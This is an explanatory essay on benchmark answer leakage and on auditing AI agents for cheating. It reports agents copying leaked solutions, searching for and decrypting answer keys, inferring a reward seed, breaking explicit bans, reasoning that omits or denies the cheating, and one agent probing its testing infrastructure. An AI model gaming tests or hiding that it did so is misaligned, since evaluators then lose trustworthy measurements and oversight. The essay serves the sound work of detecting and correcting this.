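Closing the leak did not change Qwen3.5 27B's score under the usual prompt. But the model scored almost eight points higher when told to look at the history, so the history was useful to it and it had not been using it under the usual prompt. A small change to the prompt could therefore make the score unreliable, even though it seemed sound in the first experiment.

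Gupta and colleagues report that agents told to use the leak scored 17.13 points higher with Qwen3.6 27B, and 21.12 higher with Qwen3-Coder Next, than they did with the leak closed. Compared with runs that used the usual prompt and left the leak open, the gains were 15.41 and 6.76 points. Qwen3-Coder Next gained less in the second comparison because it was already using the leak without being told to, and its score fell 14.36 points when the researchers closed the leak. The developer's published score for that model is 44.3%, close to the result with the leak closed, so the developer may have tested it without the leak or with an agent that didn't exploit it.

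Some of these gains may be legitimate. The instruction also made the agents read earlier history, which they were allowed to use and can explain why code was written a certain way. A fourth condition, with the same instruction but the leak closed, would separate the two effects. For each model, the evaluator would subtract the fourth score from the score in the second column.

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) exposed answers more openly in one *ReplicationBench* experiment. Their agents had to recompute 111 results from 20 astrophysics papers, using the papers and the original data. The researchers normally blank out the relevant numbers in each paper. In this experiment they left the numbers in, but still told the agents in the prompt not to copy them.

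| Model | Numbers hidden | Numbers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 23% |
| o3 | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 16% |

The right-hand column comes from a single run, and the hidden scores have standard deviations of two or three points, so the small decreases mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise of 27 points is far too large to attribute to that variation. Ye and colleagues found that some agents copied numbers directly, often after several failed attempts at the calculation. GPT-5 had access to the same answers and apparently made little use of them. These are 2025 models, and the result is better evidence of how differently models respond to the same leak than of how any current model behaves.

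When evaluators expose the answer deliberately, they know which runs had it available, so they can also test whether a monitor catches the copying. Ye and colleagues report that monitors based on language models easily caught most cheating, particularly guessed answers.

The researchers also took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess every result. No model got more than 8.3% right. This is a rough estimate of what memory and guesswork could contribute when the numbers were hidden, though Ye and colleagues caution that it is not a strict upper limit.

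### Answers found on the web

Research agents usually reach leaked answers through web search. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that search agents reached copies of the test on the dataset website Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. According to NIST, the US standards agency, blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%. That figure presumably refers to the affected questions, because leaked answers to 3% of the questions cannot change the overall score by more than three points. If so, the overall score would have fallen by less than half a point.

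Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. They sort leaks into three grades, according to whether the leak reveals the test's web address, the wording of a question or the answer itself. Their highest estimate comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. Tongyi Deep Research scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 where the researchers detected no leak.

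The agent scored 20.8% on the first 77 questions and 29.2% on the other 72. This is weaker evidence than a paired experiment because the two sets contain different questions, and the standard error of the 8.4-point difference is about seven points. The agent found an explicit answer to three of the 149 questions and got all three right, which raised its overall score by at most two points. The rest of the difference would have to come from chance, a difference in difficulty, milder leaks or leaks that the detector missed.

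Wang and colleagues also ran two commercial agents on the same 100 medical exam questions with search on and off. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It got 99 right with search and 97 without. Its score could hardly depend on those pages, because the model already knew nearly all the answers. Step Deep Research found answers to nine questions and scored 93 with search and 92 without.

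### Solutions inserted by the harness

A test harness can leak information to an agent even if the agent doesn't search for it. *USACO* is a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. In one case, a test harness inserted solutions into the prompt for 107 of them.

The fault affected 35% of the benchmark's problems. If an agent could have solved 40% of those problems unaided and copied the solution correctly every time, the fault would have added 21 points to its score (0.35 × 60). An agent that could have solved 80% of them unaided would have gained 7 points (0.35 × 20). The fault therefore helps weak agents most and makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is.

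Comparing models on the same harness would not reveal the problem, since every model receives the same help. The agent has also done nothing wrong by using what its prompt contains. The evaluator should inspect the prompt exactly as the model receives it and rerun the 107 problems without the solutions. Comparing them with the other 200 problems in the original run would be quicker, but the two groups may differ in difficulty because the benchmark ranges from beginner problems to very advanced ones.

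### When closing a leak also removes legitimate help

If an evaluator switches off the internet and an agent's score falls, some of the fall may come from losing help that programmers ordinarily use at work, such as documentation, search results for error messages and examples of how other people have used a library. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* acknowledges that searching documentation and code history are real skills, even though the same searches can turn up an answer.

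Turning off search removes legitimate information as well as leaked answers, so the fall in score can overstate the effect of the leaks. Wang and colleagues report that on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Tongyi Deep Research scored 87.3% with search and 72.5% without, a fall of almost 15 points. With search, it found explicit answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added only about 2.4 points (0.24 × 10), and most of the fall came from losing legitimate information. But an agent may search longest on the questions it finds hardest, and so find more leaked answers to them. If so, it might have done worse on those questions than on the rest without the leaks, in which case the leaks added more than 2.4 points.

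An evaluator can run the tasks under three conditions, with full access, with only the leaked material blocked, and with no access. The drop in score from the first condition to the second estimates the effect of the leak, and the drop from the second to the third estimates the value of the remaining access.

For the middle condition, the evaluator can save a fixed collection of documentation and software packages from before the repair existed, and let agents search only that. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same isolated collection, which also makes the comparison fairer. Evaluators have to choose the contents for each test, though, because a collection that suits one test may contain the answers to another. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 exam questions, but its leakage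 rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

A narrower block leaves more of the real working environment in place. The software company Superconductor found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 implementations by Grok 4.5. In one, the agent noticed that a later version of the project already had the feature it was supposed to build, then found the change and copied it. Superconductor reran the tasks after blocking later project history and the sites of GitHub, which hosts the public code, but leaving earlier history and other internet access available.

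Narrow blocks can miss other copies of the answer. An agent barred from GitHub might install a newer release of the same package, which already contains the repair. Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that it discovered its own history leak after a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by about 20% during training. Removing the later history stopped that shortcut, but staff reviewed more runs and found several other kinds, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

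A second leak of the same answer can distort the measurement as well as weaken the defence. Suppose the fix for a bug is available both in the code history and on a website, and an agent that cannot find it in one place looks in the other. Closing either channel alone would leave the score unchanged, and the evaluator might conclude that neither mattered. The evaluator would have to close both to see how much the agent depended on the answer.

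Some searches are hard to classify however carefully the evaluator designs the block. Appen cites a run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in which GPT-5.4 looked up the commands from a specific speedrun (a record of someone completing a game as fast as possible) that corresponded to the task. Looking them up might be sensible if a user only wanted the job done, but it defeats a test of whether the agent can work out the commands itself.

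## Can an agent's transcript show where its answer came from?

Rerunning tasks with a leak closed shows how much an agent's score depended on the leak, but the evaluator has to find it first. Evaluators often do this by reading transcripts of the agent's runs. If an agent downloaded a page of solutions, its transcript should contain the request, the page and whatever the agent did next.

Few evaluators have time to read every transcript, so language models do most of the reading. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) collected 1,518 runs on Cybench's hacking puzzles, which came to about 168,000 messages.

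### How a transcript audit works

CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the design, which leads to an audit in five steps:

1. Write a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Add an "other" category for anything unexpected.
2. Give a language model the rubric, the transcript, the score and the intended solution.
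3. Have the model report each suspected case with a reason, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. Collect reports from three different models and average their confidence. CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5.
5. Have a person read the flagged messages and confirm or reject each case.

A reviewer that doesn't know the intended solution can mistake a legitimately found flag for a leaked one, because puzzle designers hide flags in many different places. CAISI got far fewer false alarms once it gave reviewers the solutions. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, including every internet search, and tightened the rubric after people had read the results. Cases where the three models disagreed showed which rules were unclear.

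The human check is essential when cheating is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain a successful cheat, and a reviewer model catches all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 10 of its 13 flags will be false alarms.

People should also read some transcripts themselves. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and runs from agents that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. Either pattern may mean the agent found a shortcut.

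### Estimating what the audit missed

Checking the flagged passages removes false alarms but doesn't find cases that the models missed. To estimate how many they missed, people have to label some transcripts whether or not the models flagged them. The labels can then be used to estimate the audit's *precision*, which is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its *sensitivity*, which is the share of real cases that it flags.

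*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both for its audit tool, HackDetect, on 53 transcripts from the benchmark Frontier Science. Agents were meant to derive the answers, but many found the paper a problem was based on and copied the solution.

| Human label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| copied from the source | 29 | 9 |
| derived the answer | 2 | 10 |
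| remembered it, used no tools | 0 | 3 |

Precision was 29/31, or 94%, and sensitivity was 29/38, or 76%. An evaluator can use these figures to correct a count:

real cases ≈ flagged cases × precision / sensitivity.

HackDetect flagged 331 of 494 successful Frontier Science runs (67%), mostly for this kind of copying. If it was as sensitive across all these runs as it was on the 38 copied solutions, there were about 406 real cases (82%). This estimate is very uncertain because 38 solutions are too few to measure sensitivity well. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 61% to 87%, and at the lower end the correction gives more real cases than there were runs.

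Sensitivity also determines how many transcripts an evaluator must examine before a clean result means much. If a share v of transcripts contains a violation and the reviewer catches a share s of those, then

P(nothing found in n transcripts) = (1 − v × s)ⁿ.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many transcripts a reviewer must read, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. A person who catches 80% of violations needs to read about 75, and a model that catches half needs to read about 120. By the same formula, ruling out a rate of 0.3% takes about 1,250 transcripts for the person and 2,000 for the model. A spot check of 50 transcripts will therefore usually miss a rare leak.

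Mohl and colleagues built model-based scanners for four kinds of flaw, including access to the answer, and used them to find verified problems in five widely used benchmarks. Random checks by people would probably have missed some of these problems. However, the scanners' performance varied considerably between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and models, so an evaluator cannot assume that a sensitivity measured on one benchmark will hold on another. In the final test, the human graders saw the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to miss violations that the scanners had missed. This would make the scanners seem more sensitive than they were.

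Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed signs of cheating in long transcripts, those with more than 100 messages. They added a simple program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and search terms. The model then reviewed again each case where its result differed from the program's, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

### Three cheating rates for one benchmark

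Audits of Cybench have reported cheating rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. The 3.4% figure comes from the Meerkat study of April 2026, as summarised by Kouremetis and colleagues, whose own study in July reported the 37.1% figure.

| Audit | Rate | Cases | Out of | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | 0.3% | 4 | all runs | solving a puzzle with a flag or walkthrough found online |
| Meerkat, April 2026 | 3.4% | 16 | 464 successful runs | solving it with a published solution or by overwriting tests |
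| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | 37.1% | 78 | 210 successful runs | succeeding in a run with any sign of cheating |

The rates differ partly because their denominators differ. Hamin and Edelman give CAISI's figure as a share of all runs, including failures, and call it a lower bound. Four cases at 0.3% imply about 1,300 runs. The July study's 37.1% is 78 of 210 successful runs. Those successes came from 506 runs, so the rate comparable to CAISI's is 78/506, or 15.4%. That is roughly 50 times CAISI's rate, whereas dividing 37.1% by 0.3% gives more than 120 times. The Meerkat and July figures are both shares of successful runs, and they differ by a factor of 11.

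The July study also defined cheating more broadly. CAISI and Meerkat counted runs that succeeded because of the cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a success as cheated if the agent had searched for the name of the puzzle's competition or looked for flag files on its own machine, even if it found nothing useful. Agents may therefore have solved some of the 78 honestly after such a search failed. The researchers also attribute the gap to counting failed attempts, but the 37.1% covers only successes. Failed attempts raise a separate figure, for how often agents tried to cheat.

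The audits also used different models, tasks and tools. CAISI ran all 40 Cybench puzzles with models no newer than GPT-5. GPT-5 accounted for three of its four cases, and OpenAI's older o3 accounted for the other. The July study ran 22 mostly newer models on the 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. It gave them dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, while the agents that CAISI caught had reached the web through general programming tools. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model named in both audits, and neither found that it had solved a puzzle by cheating. This is weak evidence that the audits agree, because the model solved none of the puzzles in the July study under the comparable instructions.

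Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have kept the earlier rates down. That explanation doesn't fit CAISI, which found that its Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Newer models, better search tools and a broader definition could have contributed to the increase. To separate these causes, someone would have to apply the same rubric to both sets of transcripts.

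### What happened when the instructions banned cheating

With no instruction about cheating, the 22 models in the July study solved 41.5% of the puzzles, but only 26.1% if solutions with signs of cheating are excluded. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, which is right only if the agents would have failed all of those puzzles had they not cheated. The researchers also ran the same puzzles with two kinds of ban, and the results suggest that the agents could have solved some of the puzzles on which they cheated without doing so.

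| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Solved | Solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| list of banned actions, automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The middle row covers 21 models, because one model barely attempted the puzzles in that condition.

When the instructions banned cheating, the models solved 8 to 10 percentage points more of the puzzles without cheating, so they could evidently have solved many of the puzzles they had cheated on. The original score was 41.5%, and the models solved 34.4% honestly under the strict ban, which suggests that cheating raised the score by about 7 points, less than half of the apparent 15. Each agent attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and its result differed between two conditions 18.9% of the time even when it cheated in neither. Over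 506 runs, this variation gives the 7-point estimate a standard error of about 2 points.

Simply deleting the cheated successes can be misleading, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. Without a ban, it solved 19 of the 23 puzzles but showed signs of cheating on 11 of those, which leaves a score of 8. It solved 20 under the milder ban and 14 under the strict one, all without cheating. The drop from 20 to 14 may be partly chance, but the threat of automatic failure may also have discouraged legitimate research.

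The bans also changed how agents cheated. Agents made improper web searches in 161 runs without a ban and in 25 with the strict ban. But the number of runs in which an agent searched its own machine for the answer rose slightly, from 15 to 20, and seven models did this that had not done so without a ban. An auditor who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how well the ban worked.

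A model's cheating rate depends partly on its instructions. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of the puzzles without a ban and 8.7% under the strict ban. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for the same model on AISI's own hacking tests, which have explicit rules.

### Anthropic's BrowseComp investigation

In March 2026 Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and corrected its scores on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the new method flagged 11 answers from a version in which several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The agents got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

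For Opus 4.6 working alone, the new method found three cases the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these answers wrong without running the questions again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports the same correction for nine answers, which lowered that model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. If these models could also have answered most of the questions without the leaks, the corrections were too large. Either way, the leaks raised each score by less than one percentage point.

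In many of the leaks, an agent searching for facts came across a published copy of the answer. In rarer cases, the model recognised which test it was taking and searched for the answer key. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI incidents, recorded this behaviour in *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

Blocking pages known to contain answers works better against ordinary leaks than against a model that has identified the test, because such a model can look for copies the evaluator doesn't know about. But that model's transcript is easier to interpret. An agent may open a leaked page during honest research, but it has no legitimate reason to search for the answer key.

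### Seeing an answer without needing it

Even a transcript that contains the leaked answer may not show whether the agent used it. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, audited search agents on BrowseComp and similar tests. They counted a leak only if an agent had tried to reach a site or page connected with the benchmark and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text matched the question. They also published excerpts, which vary in how much they prove:

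- One agent opened a dataset record that contained the reference answer, and wrote that the record gave the answer directly. This is strong evidence of use.
- Another guessed that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found the official answer. Its final answer matched, but it had already found the same answer in independent sources.
- A third found an online discussion that corrected the official answer to its question. It repeated the correction in its reasoning, yet the grader marked its final answer wrong.

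The low score in the last case does not prove that the agent ignored the answer it saw, because the excerpt does not show why the grader rejected the answer. The agent may have submitted something else, or the grader may have made a mistake.

In programming tasks, a reviewer can more easily find evidence that an agent did not use a leak, by comparing the leaked file with the submitted code. Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 21 runs of a machine-learning benchmark. In some runs, the agent had read a file it was not supposed to see, but its submission contained nothing from that file. HackDetect did not flag these runs, and its results matched the human labels in all 21.

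Proof that an agent used leaked information doesn't show how much its performance depended on that information. When Pang and colleagues closed the leaks, one agent's accuracy on the affected questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, but another's fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%.

Some leaks leave nothing obviously suspicious in the transcript. Shao and colleagues built a test in which an agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. The agent worked out the random seed that the software used to generate the rewards, then used it to pick the best option every time. It never opened a private file, so a reviewer would have to know how the test generated its random numbers to recognise the shortcut.

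### Remembering an answer without a visible step

A transcript records what reached the agent during the test, so it cannot show what the model learned in training. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without access to the web or files. If a model searches the web only to confirm an answer it learned in training, its transcript can still look like careful research.

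HackDetect flagged none of the three remembered answers in its validation sample, and Shao and colleagues treat such answers as outside its scope. A clean transcript audit is therefore evidence about leaks in the test environment and on the web, but not about training contamination.

A correct answer that appears with no working does not prove that the model memorised it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested models on mathematics questions with all of the written reasoning removed, and the models sometimes still gave the right answer. The paper considers whether they had memorised the answers or worked them out internally without writing anything down. The text looks the same in both cases, so the researchers had to change the questions to investigate which was more likely.

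### What models write about their own cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an auditor cannot rely on that reasoning to reveal cheating. In AISI's July 2026 report on hacking tests, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but their reasoning often did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules, because the model determines how much to write at each step. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it could not see their full reasoning, a restriction that many outside evaluators also face.

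AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In the July Cybench study, 43 runs under the strict ban included a cheating attempt, and the researchers found seven instances in which the model mentioned the ban before breaking it. An auditor who searched only for such mentions would have missed most of the attempts.

Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. The models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, and AISI says these models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. An auditor can use an admission to find the relevant part of the transcript, but a denial is weak evidence that nothing happened.

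An auditor should therefore rely mainly on what the agent did. Records from outside the transcript can help. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI would have received that alert whatever the model wrote about its intentions.

### Looking for signs inside the model

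In principle, evaluators could look for remembered answers in a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes while producing a response. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from those numbers. An evaluator would train the probe on answers the model is known to have memorised and others it must have worked out, then apply it to the model's test answers.

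A probe can score well in such an experiment without detecting memory. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) explains the problem for probes meant to identify which type of reasoning a model is using. Researchers usually take examples of each type from a different dataset, so the vocabulary and layout change along with the type of reasoning, and the probe may respond only to the vocabulary and layout.

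The same would happen if the memorised answers came from an old benchmark and the others from newly written questions. A probe could separate the two sets with 95% accuracy by detecting the old benchmark's style. It would then flag questions from that benchmark even if the model had never seen them. The same kind of distribution shift causes false alarms in statistical tests for contamination.

The accuracy of such a probe is therefore informative only if exposure is the sole difference between the two groups of questions. A researcher could ensure this by training a model on a random half of a new benchmark, then fitting the probe to some questions from both halves and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The result might still not apply to another model or benchmark.

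Outside evaluators would also need access to the model's internal activity, which most companies do not give them. Developers have that access, and Anthropic tried several ways of reading this activity when it investigated Opus 4.6's behaviour. Even an accurate probe would show only that the model had seen a question or was remembering its answer. Evaluators would still need altered questions to test whether the model depended on that memory.
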